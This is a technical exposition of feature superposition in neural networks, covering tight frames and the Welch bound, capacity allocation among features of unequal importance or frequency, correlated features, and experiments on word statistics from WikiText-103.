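Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to explain why wider language models have lower losses. The features in their toy model differ in frequency. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that usually shrinks the weights. Reversing its sign pushed every feature vector towards unit length, so the network stored nearly all the features.

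In these networks, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. The proposed explanation is that one active feature adds an error of about (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to another's output, and these squares average about 1/m when the vectors are well spread.

The overlaps varied with feature frequency, however. The more frequent features had vectors longer than 1, and the mean squared overlap among these vectors closely matched the square of the Welch bound. There were about m²/2 of these vectors, close to the largest number an ETF can have, or n if n was smaller. The less frequent features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. Liu and colleagues found that the longer vectors were much closer to an ETF than random vectors are, though they did not form a perfect ETF.

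They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and its row in the model's final weight matrix as the feature vector. After they scaled these vectors to unit length, the mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m. The width-dependent part of the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

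The two measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it. Wider language models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to contribute a similar share of the loss. Tokens may also be a poor substitute for the more abstract features a model uses internally.

### Whether small overlaps imply an ETF

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites Liu and colleagues for "ETF-like features" in trained language models such as GPT-2. A mean squared overlap of about 1/m isn't enough to support that description. With 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared overlap would be 0.000224 for an ETF and 0.000244 for random directions, and a rough 1/m trend is too imprecise to distinguish values 9 percent apart. Even stacking several features on the same direction can reach the ETF's value, as the earlier table shows.

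A much better test would be the average fourth power of the overlaps divided by the square of the mean squared overlap. This ratio is 1 for an ETF, because all the overlaps are the same size, about 3 for random directions, and about 1,100 for the stacked arrangement in the table. The explanation of the loss doesn't depend on the result of this test, since it uses only the mean squared overlap.

The toy model gives stronger evidence, because Liu and colleagues compared its trained vectors with random ones. But an exact ETF of about m²/2 vectors is known in only a few dimensions, so "ETF-like" can mean only that the overlaps are unusually even in size.

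Closeness to the Welch floor is no evidence of an ETF either, since random vectors come close too. Borobia and colleagues derive this from the best linear readout of each feature. If that readout gives the feature itself a reading of exactly 1, the squares of its false readings add up to 1/ℓᵢ − 1, where ℓᵢ is the feature's leverage score. Averaging over all the features and dividing by the floor gives the ratio

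m/(n(n − m)) × (Σᵢ 1/ℓᵢ − n)

which is 1 exactly when every leverage score is m/n, as is nearly the case for random directions.

The ratio also rises slowly as leverage becomes uneven. For small variations, its excess over 1 is about n/(n − m) times the square of the relative spread in leverage, so a spread of 10 percent raises it by little more than 1 percent. The released decoders therefore differ from random sets more than their distances from the floor suggest. It also takes 4 to 40 fewer active features in the decoders than in random sets before some feature becomes unrecoverable by any linear rule with a cutoff. This is a worst-case measure, so features may still be recoverable on typical inputs.

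The decoders and the token vectors are different objects, so these results don't contradict Liu and colleagues' measurements. The decoders may be uneven because related features cluster together.

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks whose loss they could change. Networks trained on squared error had ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, and at least one feature could not be recovered even when only one was active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error had a ratio of 1.0002. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring some features to represent others better is less beneficial. Networks trained on squared error can ignore features, as the toy model shows, and an ignored feature's tiny leverage score would raise the ratio sharply.

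Even with the fourth power, the advantage of training over random directions shrank as the networks grew. At the smallest width, trained networks could handle 1.42 times as many active features as untrained ones before a feature became unrecoverable. At 400 dimensions, they could handle 1.18 times as many.

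## Features of unequal importance or frequency

The results so far mostly concern identical features. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition in real networks almost certainly involves features that differ, and they said they were far from a comprehensive theory of its geometry. But a few small cases can be solved, and the solutions predict much about which features share a dimension and which the network ignores.

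### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a model has one dimension in which to represent two independent features. The reference feature has importance 1, the extra feature has importance I, and both have density p. Elhage and colleagues compared the losses from ignoring the extra feature, ignoring the reference feature, and storing both as a digon. These losses are easy to calculate if we assume that stored vectors have unit length, the digon has zero biases, and the network outputs the mean, p/2, for an ignored feature.

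As before, an ignored feature has an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. The digon makes errors only when both of its features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case, the squared error on each output averages 1/6.

| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the extra feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Ignore the reference feature | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Digon | (1 + I)p²/6 |

The digon beats ignoring the extra feature when (1 + I)p²/6 is less than I(p/3 − p²/4). Multiplying both sides by 12/p and collecting the terms in p gives

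p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

The same steps show that the digon beats ignoring the reference feature when

p < 4/(5 + 2I)

At I = 1 both limits are 4/7, the threshold we found earlier for identical features. The digon is the best of the three solutions only when p is below both limits.

| Importance of the extra feature | Digon beats ignoring the extra feature below | Digon beats ignoring the reference feature below |
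|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.769 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.769 | 0.160 |

Turned round, the conditions give the range of importances for which sharing is best at a given density:

2p/(4 − 5p) < I < (4 − 5p)/(2p)

At a density of 0.1, the extra feature can be anywhere from about 17 times less important to about 17 times more important than the reference feature. At a density of 0.01, the factor is almost 200.

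Shi and colleagues measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, which gives another way to see these limits. Suppose sharing loses a fraction ε of each feature's variance. In units of that variance, the digon's loss is ε(1 + I) and the loss from ignoring the extra feature is I, so sharing is better when I is larger than ε/(1 − ε). Shi and colleagues find that a linear decoder loses at least half the variance of each of two sparse features in one dimension. When ε is 1/2 or more, sharing is better than ignoring the extra feature only if the extra feature is more important than the reference feature, and in that case ignoring the reference feature is better than sharing. The ReLU digon loses a fraction 2p/(4 − 3p), where p is the density, or about 5 percent at a density of 0.1.

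To test the theory, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Both the trained networks and the closed-form losses showed sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension.

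### Why the change is first-order

At a fixed density, each of the three losses is linear in I. At p = 0.2, the loss is 0.0567I for ignoring the extra feature, 0.0067(1 + I) for the digon, and a constant 0.0567 for ignoring the reference feature. The lowest possible loss comes from ignoring the extra feature up to I = 0.133, from the digon between I = 0.133 and I = 7.5, and from ignoring the reference feature above that.

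The lowest loss is continuous, but its slope falls from 0.0567 to 0.0067 at the first crossing and from 0.0067 to 0 at the second. Physicists call such a change first-order because the first derivative is discontinuous. The weights also jump, since the lines belong to separate arrangements with no intermediate arrangements between them. The extra feature's dimensionality goes from 0 to 1/2 and then to 1.

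This argument relies on fixing the lengths at one, so it's worth checking that the jump survives when they can vary. Let the extra feature's vector point away from the reference vector with length c. If the data are sparse and I is small, the part of the loss that depends on c is

p²(c²/3 − c³/6) + Ip(1 − c²)²/3

The first term is the damage to the reference feature when both are active, and the second is the extra feature's own error when it is active alone. Sharing is better when p is below 2I if c is fixed at 1, or below about 2.34I with the best c.

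At that boundary the best length is 2 − √2, or 0.59, so the extra feature enters with a dimensionality of 0.26, leaving 0.74 for the reference feature. The split becomes more even as the density falls, and the length reaches 0.92 at p = I. The change is still first-order, but the jump is smaller than in the unit-length calculation.

At the boundary, every nonzero length other than 0.59 gives a higher loss than ignoring the feature. A network that starts out ignoring an unimportant feature may therefore keep ignoring it even where sharing would be better.

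The formulas somewhat understate how often sharing is best, because adjusting the lengths and biases can improve the digon but not a solution that already stores one feature perfectly and outputs the mean of the other.

### When other features can make room

Elhage and colleagues ran the same experiment with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of one extra feature while the other two had importance 1. Their closed-form comparison had four candidates, whose losses under our assumptions are:

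| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the extra feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Ignore one of the others | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension | p²/3 |

For I below 1, the boundary between ignoring the extra feature and pairing it is still 4I/(2 + 5I). But when I is above 1, pairing the other two features always gives a lower loss than pairing the extra one, so the extra feature gets its own dimension at every density. In one dimension at a density of 0.1, it had to be more than 17 times as important as its competitor to get the dimension to itself.

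The comparison leaves out the triangle, which was slightly worse than a digon with a dedicated feature when the features were identical. For unit vectors with zero biases, the equilateral triangle has a two-active loss of (2 + I)p²/8, which at I = 2 is 50 percent more than the loss of the digon with a dedicated feature. Unequal importance therefore makes the equilateral triangle an even worse choice, although a lopsided triangle could do better than an equilateral one.

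Scherlis and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' model on six features, one of which differed in importance from the rest. With three hidden dimensions, that feature stayed in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with five it did not.

The difference arises because m dimensions can hold at most 2m features without positive interference. If the important feature takes one of five dimensions, the other five features fit into the remaining four with only one digon. If it takes one of three, the other five features have two dimensions left, which hold at most four without positive interference. Ignoring the fifth adds about p/3 to the loss, so sharing is better until the important feature is about 2/p times as important as the rest. Storing the five as a pentagon adds less loss than ignoring one, but the important feature must still be roughly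 1/(2p) times as important as the rest before sharing stops being better, or 50 times at a density of 0.01.

### Many features of graded importance

The calculation extends to a list of features if we count capacity in half-dimensions. A feature of importance I has a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4) when ignored, Ip²/6 in a digon and zero in its own dimension. The first half-dimension given to a feature therefore reduces its loss by I(p/3 − 5p²/12), and the second reduces it by Ip²/6.

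Below a density of 4/7, the first half-dimension given to a feature reduces the loss more than the second. The best way to allocate m dimensions is then to rank all the possible reductions and take the 2m largest. The most important features get a whole dimension, the next get half, and the rest get nothing. The loss is a sum of separate terms for the features, so it doesn't matter how the features that share dimensions are paired, as long as they're independent.

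Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features in five dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. For this case the rule predicts:

| Density below | Digons | Features with their own dimension | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.37 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.07 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

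The trained networks followed the same sequence. On dense data they stored the five most important features, as a linear model would. As the data became sparser, superposition began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones. The features in superposition first formed opposite pairs and later other shapes, as we'd expect once the networks have to store more than ten features.

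Elhage and colleagues describe the result for a larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, as essentially a rescaled version of the result for the smaller one. Each feature in the larger network was 0.9 times as important as the one before it, so features four places apart differed by a factor of 0.66, close to the 0.7 between successive features in the smaller network.

### Capacity allocation

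Scherlis and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of choice, in which they call feature dimensionality "capacity". They treat the loss as a function of the capacities C₁ to Cₙ, each between 0 and 1 and totaling at most m. The theory assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss, and that for each allowed set of capacities there is a matrix W that achieves it.

The best allocation then equalizes the marginal benefit, the reduction in loss from a little more capacity, across all features with fractional capacities. If two of these features had different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower benefit to the one with the higher benefit would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least the shared value when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit at 0 is no higher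 than the shared value.

Features share dimensions when capacity has diminishing returns, because spreading it over several features then brings more benefit. With increasing returns, the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or none, so superposition doesn't occur. The digon, in which two features share one dimension, shows both cases. A feature's first half-dimension is worth more than its second when the density is below 4/7, and less when the density is above 4/7.

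In the ReLU model the capacities mostly come in steps. Scherlis and colleagues' own model, the one with squaring neurons, divides capacity smoothly. As before, vᵢ is the importance of feature i and k is the kurtosis, which is high for sparse features. Write aᵢ for the squared length of feature i's vector. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all features, itself included, add up to aᵢ²/Cᵢ. The loss is then

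(k − 1) Σᵢ (aᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ (aᵢ²/Cᵢ − aᵢ²)

Interference enters only through the capacities, and the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is 2(aᵢ/Cᵢ)². When the capacities add up to m, aᵢ/Cᵢ is the eigenvalue λ of the frame operator for that feature's group. Equal marginal benefits therefore imply equal eigenvalues, so all the features that share dimensions form a single tight frame.

For k above 3, Scherlis and colleagues solve for the capacities:

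Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2]/(k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. The network ignores features with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) and gives a full dimension to those with vᵢ above λ, so the most important sharing feature can be at most (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least. In the earlier example with k = 1/p, the ratio is about 50 at a density of 0.01. For k of 3 or less, the m most important features each get a dimension and the rest get none.

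In an example with six features, three dimensions and k = 11, one feature has importance V and the rest have importance 1. The network does not represent that feature if V is below 0.29 and gives it a full dimension if V is above 1.92. Between these thresholds, the feature's capacity rises smoothly with V, reaching 1/2 at V = 1 and 0.79 at V = 1.5. The threshold for a full dimension never exceeds 2.5, however sparse the data.

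This result is very different from the ReLU model's, where an important feature can stay in superposition at 50 times the importance of the others. Fitting five features into two dimensions introduces positive interference in the ReLU model, but the squaring model can divide the two dimensions evenly among the five features without creating a new kind of interference.

Scherlis and colleagues mapped the capacities numerically for both models, using the square, the ReLU and the GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) as activation functions. In their own model, the capacity changed steadily between 0 and 1 when the data were sparse. In Elhage and colleagues' model, it stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, which Scherlis and colleagues attribute to digons.

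### The fundamental inequality

Frame theory has its own answer to what happens when vectors differ in length. In a tight frame with squared lengths a₁ to aₙ, the frame operator is λ times the identity, with λ = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/m. Let u be the unit vector along w₁. Then

λ = uᵀFu = a₁ + Σ_{j≠1} (wⱼ · u)²

so λ is at least a₁. The same goes for every other vector, which gives the fundamental inequality: no squared length in a tight frame can exceed 1/m of the total. Casazza, Fickus and colleagues (2003), in *Physical laws governing finite tight frames*, obtained it from an analogy with Coulomb's law.

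The inequality is also sufficient. In a tight frame each capacity is aᵢ/λ, so the inequality requires every capacity to be at most 1. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a tight frame exists for any capacities between 0 and 1 that sum to m.

The proof uses two operations. The first replaces a vector with two shorter ones along the same line whose squared lengths add up to the original's, which leaves the frame operator unchanged. The second takes the complement, which turns n vectors in m dimensions into n vectors in n − m dimensions and changes each capacity C to 1 − C. For example, a unit vector on a line can be split into three vectors with capacities of 1/3 each. The complement is a triangle in two dimensions, whose three vectors have capacities of 2/3 each.

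If one vector is too long for a tight frame, the frame potential is lowest when that vector has a dimension to itself. We then test the inequality on the other vectors in the remaining m − 1 dimensions, removing the longest again if necessary, until the rest can form a tight frame.

The reason is the tilting argument from the Benedetto–Fickus theorem, which shows that at a minimum of the frame potential, the vectors in every group except the one with the smallest eigenvalue must be linearly independent. Independent vectors that form a tight frame are at right angles, so each has its own dimension. Heineken, Llarena and Morillas (2016), in *On the minimizers of the fusion frame potential*, prove a version for subspaces of any dimension, which includes vectors as the one-dimensional case. *Frame completions with prescribed norms* (2016) recounts that local minima are still global when the lengths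 are fixed but unequal.

Three vectors in two dimensions with squared lengths 3, 1 and 1 cannot form a tight frame, because 3 is more than half of the total, 5. The long vector takes one dimension, with eigenvalue 3, and the two short ones share the other, with eigenvalue 2. The frame potential is therefore 9 + 4 = 13. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) gives the general lower bound, the square of the total divided by the dimension m, which is 12.5 here and which only tight frames reach. The dimensionalities of the three vectors are 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

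A triangle turns into a digon with a dedicated feature as one of its vectors gets longer. With squared lengths of 1, 1 and 1, the tight frame can be an equilateral triangle. With 1.5, 1 and 1, the two shorter vectors can sit about 111 degrees from the long one and 139 degrees from each other, and the dimensionalities are 0.86, 0.57 and 0.57. At 2, 1 and 1, the short vectors are opposite each other and the long one is at right angles to both. Lengthening the long vector further doesn't change any of the dimensionalities.

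This describes the squaring model very well. Its most important features have their own dimensions, with the largest eigenvalues, and all the features that share dimensions form a single tight frame. It also resembles the ReLU model's solution for three features, where the important feature has its own dimension and the other two share one.

But the resemblance is partly misleading, because frame theory takes the vectors' lengths as given, whereas the network learns them in training. When there is no positive interference, the one-active loss is lowest at unit length for every feature, regardless of importance. A dedicated feature then has eigenvalue 1 and a digon has eigenvalue 2, whereas the frame-potential minimum always gives the larger eigenvalue to the dedicated feature. For three unit vectors in two dimensions, a digon with a dedicated feature has a frame potential of 5, more than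 the triangle's 4.5. The ReLU network therefore dedicates a dimension to the important feature because errors on that feature add more to the loss, not because its vector is long.

Frame theory is also indifferent to sign, so in the 3, 1, 1 example the two short vectors could just as well coincide.

The freedom to choose feature lengths may help explain why the ReLU model forms small groups. Scherlis and colleagues note that in one large tight frame, each feature's capacity determines its length, up to a common scale. That suits their model, where the best lengths follow this relation anyway. With small groups, the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number, but each group can have its own scale. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the ReLU model benefits more from free lengths than from free capacities. A dedicated feature and both features in a digon can have unit length, whereas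 in a single tight frame a feature with twice the capacity of another must have twice its squared length.

### Frequency and the altered pentagon

Rarity and low importance have quite different effects in a digon, even though a rare feature and an unimportant one both contribute little to the loss when the network ignores them.

Suppose two equally important features have densities p₁ and p₂. Storing them as a digon has a loss of p₁p₂/3, and ignoring feature 2 has a loss of p₂/3 − p₂²/4. The digon is better when

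p₁ + (3/4)p₂ < 1

Making feature 2 rarer makes this condition easier to satisfy. The benefit of storing the feature shrinks, but so does the number of collisions with its partner. Making a feature less important reduces the benefit without reducing the collisions, so a network may ignore an unimportant feature that occurs as often as its partner.

Positive interference removes this advantage of rarity, because a common feature produces false outputs on a rare one whether or not the rare one is active. In the one-active loss at zero bias, a pair of features with a positive inner product t costs

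(Iᵢpⱼ + Iⱼpᵢ)t²/3

If all importances are 1, making feature i extremely rare reduces this cost by at most half.

Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in a regular pentagon whose five features all initially had a density of 0.05. When that feature became more frequent, the other features' vectors moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. When it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two digons and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero.

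The pair cost accounts for the stretching. Keeping unit lengths and zero biases, we can find the angles with the lowest total cost:

| Density of the altered feature, relative to the others | Angle to each of its neighbours | Other angles between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7° | 68.9° |
| 1 | 72° | 72° |
| 1/2 | 68.3° | 74.5° |
| Close to 0 | 62.9° | 78.0° |

The angles change fairly little, even for a feature that almost never occurs. Its neighbours must still not produce false outputs on it, so it takes up space even after it stops being useful. The loss from ignoring it falls in proportion to its density, so at a low enough density ignoring it must be better.

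We can estimate when two digons have a lower loss than a regular pentagon. Let the altered feature be r times as frequent as the others. In the sparse limit, and in units of the others' density, two digons have a loss of r/3. A regular pentagon with the best common length and bias has a loss of 0.0158 per feature, weighted by frequency, for a total of 0.0158(4 + r). The two losses are equal at r ≈ 0.2, and the digons have the lower loss below that.

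A stretched pentagon does at least as well as a regular one, so the collapse shouldn't happen until the altered feature is less than a fifth as frequent as the others. With the others at the experiment's density of 0.05, the altered feature's density would have to be below about 0.01, although inputs with two active features could change this threshold somewhat.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of the worse solutions from their repeated fits along with the best, and each geometry formed a separate curve. The collapse happened where the pentagon's curve crossed the curve for two digons. At the crossing, the lowest loss changes slope and the weights jump, so this is a first-order change, as it is with two features in one dimension.

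*Toy Models of Superposition* concludes that, at least in some cases, unequal features deform the uniform shapes or make the network jump from one shape to another, without creating an entirely new regime. The evidence for this is limited, because it comes from one pentagon with one altered feature. When every feature has a different frequency, there may be no uniform shape to deform.

Ivanov and colleagues studied a case closer to this, training networks with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9. In an appendix, they report that within a group, each feature's dimensionality is proportional to its squared length, as it is for identical features. They support this with plots but don't report how good the fit is.

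If the fit is good, features of unequal frequency still organize into orthogonal tight frames, and the vectors within a frame can differ in length. The proportionality doesn't determine those lengths, so we can't use it to predict how much of a dimension a feature of a given frequency will get. In Liu and colleagues' networks, more frequent features had longer vectors, but because of the reversed weight decay, this may not hold in the original model.

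## Correlated and anticorrelated features

Two independent features with density p are both active with probability p², and most of the losses worked out so far depend on that. Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs, and a sentence is seldom in both French and German.

Let r be the probability that two features are both active. The digon's loss is r/3, which equals p²/3 when the features are independent. If they are always active together, the loss is p/3, which is 20 times the loss for independent features at a density of p = 0.05. If they are never active together, the loss is zero at any density.

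The last case explains a result in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its small networks stored mutually exclusive features as opposite pairs, even though each feature was active in about half the samples. The post calls this a bit surprising because the features aren't sparse, but a digon only requires r to be small, and sparsity is one of the ways to make it small.

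### When an overlap lowers the loss

With independent features, an overlap could at best do no harm. With correlated features it can help, which is easiest to see in the linear model. Take two features with variance v and covariance c, and measure each from its mean, since the bias takes care of the means. If their vectors have squared length s and inner product t, the average squared error of the first output is

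(1 − s)²v − 2(1 − s)tc + t²v

When c is zero, the overlap contributes only t²v, which is never negative. When c is positive and s is below 1, the middle term subtracts more than the last term adds if the overlap is small and positive. The second feature then supplies part of the signal that is missing because the first feature's vector is short. If s is 1, the middle term vanishes and the overlap adds only noise again, so overlap can help only a feature stored at less than full length.

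The extreme case of correlation is two features that always have the same value x. They can share one dimension, with both pointing the same way and having squared length 1/2. Each output is then x/2 + x/2 = x, where one x/2 comes from the feature itself and the other is interference from the second feature.

### The best linear solution

For n features with covariance matrix C, the loss of the linear model with the best bias is

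tr((I − G)C(I − G)), where G = WᵀW

Because G has rank at most m, every output lies (apart from a fixed shift) in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The closest point to the input in a given subspace is its orthogonal projection, so no G can do better than the projector P onto that subspace. With G = P, the loss is tr(C) − tr(PC). The second term is the variance of the data inside the subspace, and it is largest when the subspace is spanned by the top m principal components, which are the m eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. Using these eigenvectors as the rows of W gives G = P, so the model can reach this optimum.

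The rows of W are then orthonormal, so WWᵀ = I. The feature vectors therefore form a tight frame for any covariance, and their dimensionalities add up to m. A tight frame isn't evidence of packing, since a network that only does principal component analysis (PCA) also produces one.

The covariance C determines which tight frame results, and most tight frames give features unequal dimensionalities. Each feature's dimensionality equals its squared length Pᵢᵢ, which is high for features with a lot of variance in the top components and can be zero for others. The dimensionalities all equal m/n only for special covariances. One sufficient condition is that C has symmetries that carry any feature to any other, and that its mth and (m+1)th largest eigenvalues differ. The symmetries then leave P unchanged, so its diagonal entries are all equal.

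This calculation gives some familiar shapes without any ReLU. If n equally variable features all have the same negative pairwise covariance, as when exactly one of them is active at a time, the direction of least variance is (1, 1, …, 1). Dropping it leaves a regular simplex in n − 1 dimensions. If the shared covariance is positive, (1, 1, …, 1) has the most variance, and a network with one dimension gives every feature the same vector. If the covariance is zero, all projectors do equally well, which is why a shortened triangle did exactly as well as dropping a feature.

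For two features in one dimension with positive covariance, the best linear solution merges them into their average. The loss is v − c, and if ρ is their correlation, each feature loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of its variance. Shi and colleagues' figure of one half is the uncorrelated case. With the toy model's uniform values, v − c equals p/3 − r/4, which is below the digon's r/3 when

r/p > 4/7

Merging has a lower loss than a digon only if, when one feature is active, its partner is active more than 4/7 of the time. For features that are either on or off, the merged loss is p − r and the digon's loss is 2r, so the threshold falls to 1/3.

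### An order of preference

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested correlated and anticorrelated features by grouping features into sets. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all inactive, though their values are drawn separately. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that networks store correlated features at right angles when there is room. When there isn't, they place the features as close together as possible, so that interference is positive rather than negative. With still less room, they merge the features and store only their principal component. They store anticorrelated features in opposite directions.

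The order follows from a calculation for one correlated pair. The losses below are in units of p, with zero biases and, at each angle, the shared vector length that minimizes the loss.

| Arrangement of the pair | Best squared length | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right angles | 1 | 0 |
| 60° apart | 0.69 | 0.036 |
| Same direction (merged) | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 120° apart | 1.37 | 0.083 |
| Opposite | 1.50 | 0.292 |
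| One feature ignored | 1 | 0.333 |

Placing the vectors side by side gives a lower loss than spreading them apart only because the vectors can shrink. If they were fixed at unit length, the loss would be 0.167 at 60 degrees and 0.125 at 120 degrees, so negative interference would be better than positive.

The first experiments put four features in two dimensions. With two correlated pairs, the partners ended up at right angles, and with two anticorrelated pairs they ended up opposite each other. Both arrangements are the square that independent features form, with different labels on its corners. When correlated partners are at right angles, each digon holds one feature from each pair. Its two features are independent, and the total loss is 2p²/3, compared with 2p/3 if partners were opposite. Placing anticorrelated partners opposite each other gives no loss.

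A larger network stored 20 features, in two correlated sets of ten, in ten hidden dimensions. The vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, a structure Elhage and colleagues call a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks also have this structure, researchers could ignore superposition when studying inputs that activate only one set, and use methods such as PCA that superposition would otherwise undermine.

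A commenter in the LessWrong thread *toy models and tegum products* argued that interference between correlated features is so much worse that networks should set it to zero, and that tegum products do this efficiently. This explanation is incomplete, because two sets of ten perpendicular vectors avoid all interference within each set however one set is rotated relative to the other, and the result usually has no tegum factors. The digons appear because the interference between the two sets should also be negative.

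### The hexagon that collapses

Three correlated pairs in two dimensions cannot all keep their partners at right angles and also avoid positive interference between pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that the features instead formed a hexagon with partners side by side. They add that six independent features do not form such a hexagon.

Correlation makes the hexagon's loss much lower. Paired features are always active together, so the positive overlap between them can't produce a false output. The remaining false outputs are smaller because the contributions from the two active partners partly cancel. Each corner next to the active pair is 60 degrees from one partner and 120 degrees from the other, which gives the contributions opposite signs. When one pair is active and the vectors have their best squared length of 2/3, the regular hexagon has a loss of 0.056. Merging each pair into a single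 direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, gives a loss of 0.083.

As the density rises, the pairs merge one after another:

| Approximate density | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Hexagon, no pairs merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Most like PCA |

The likely cause is inputs in which two pairs are active. In the hexagon, a second pair active at average strength adds −0.5 to one output of the first pair and 0 to the other. In the merged arrangement, it adds −0.25 to each, which halves the sum of squares. Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition trade off, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition, but they leave the details open.

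### Ten thousand words

Linked sets are a crude model of correlation. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same ReLU autoencoder on real word statistics. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every word that occurs in them and a 0 for the rest. The features are known exactly, as in the original toy model, but now they have the correlations of ordinary writing.

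They call interference constructive when it pushes an output towards its correct value. If the data lie in a subspace of m dimensions, the best linear solution reproduces them perfectly, and the interference on output i is

(1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ

This is proportional to the signal and is zero when the feature is inactive. Real data lie only approximately in such a subspace, and the part outside it can produce false outputs. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these, so one network can use both mechanisms.

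The first experiment used a small artificial dataset with 12 on-off features standing for the months. Each sample was generated from a point on the circle of the year, and months closer to that point were more likely to be active. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it placed pairs of months in opposite directions instead. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

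Digons need at least six dimensions to hold all 12 features. With the paper's default settings, and ignoring a small random blur, we estimate that about 4.3 of the 12 months are active per sample on average, so the data are far from sparse. Opposite months are both active in only 0.5 percent of samples, compared with 13 percent if they were independent, so pairing them in digons adds very little loss.

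| Hidden dimensions | Loss with the top principal components | Loss with digons of opposite months, others ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The two solutions are about equal at five dimensions, and the digons are far better at six. A ReLU also improves the circle a little by removing negative outputs, which may be why the switch came at six.

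The 12 months form the corners of a regular polygon, which is a uniform polytope and a tight frame. Packing can't explain this arrangement, because the heptagon was the largest regular polygon worth storing in a plane for independent features. The symmetry here comes from the data, and the order of the corners matters because neighbouring months occur together.

### Weight decay and total length

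Weight decay gives a second reason to expect PCA-like solutions, because it penalizes the total squared length of the feature vectors. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires vectors of about unit length, so storing n features this way takes a total of about n. The PCA-like solution is a projector onto m dimensions, which has a trace of m, so its total is only m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. Weight decay therefore favours the PCA-like solution more strongly when the bottleneck is narrow.

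The comparison is a little generous, because a filtering network doesn't have to store everything. A network made entirely of digons stores 2m features with a total of 2m, only twice the projector's total. But it leaves out 8,000 of the words, while the projector can represent part of almost every word.

The experiments fit the argument. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Clusters also appeared among words that the network reconstructed poorly, so a word's position can reflect its meaning even when the network can't recover the word accurately.

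### December and Christmas

With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the vectors for the months lay in a circle when projected onto their two main directions. No two of them were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered 98 percent of their variance. The vectors for seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If all 12 months appear together, their contributions nearly cancel. The results held up on a second collection of web text, in which the days of the week formed a circle.

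A word's context can contribute more to its reconstruction than the word itself. When "Christmas" is the only active word, its output is about 0.2 instead of 1. The network recovers almost nothing from "Beatles" alone, but it recovers more than half of the word's variance in real samples. The other words improve the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the samples that contain it. When the same context occurs without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false output.

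With sparse, independent features, inputs with one active feature are the easiest. For "Beatles", such an input is close to the worst case.

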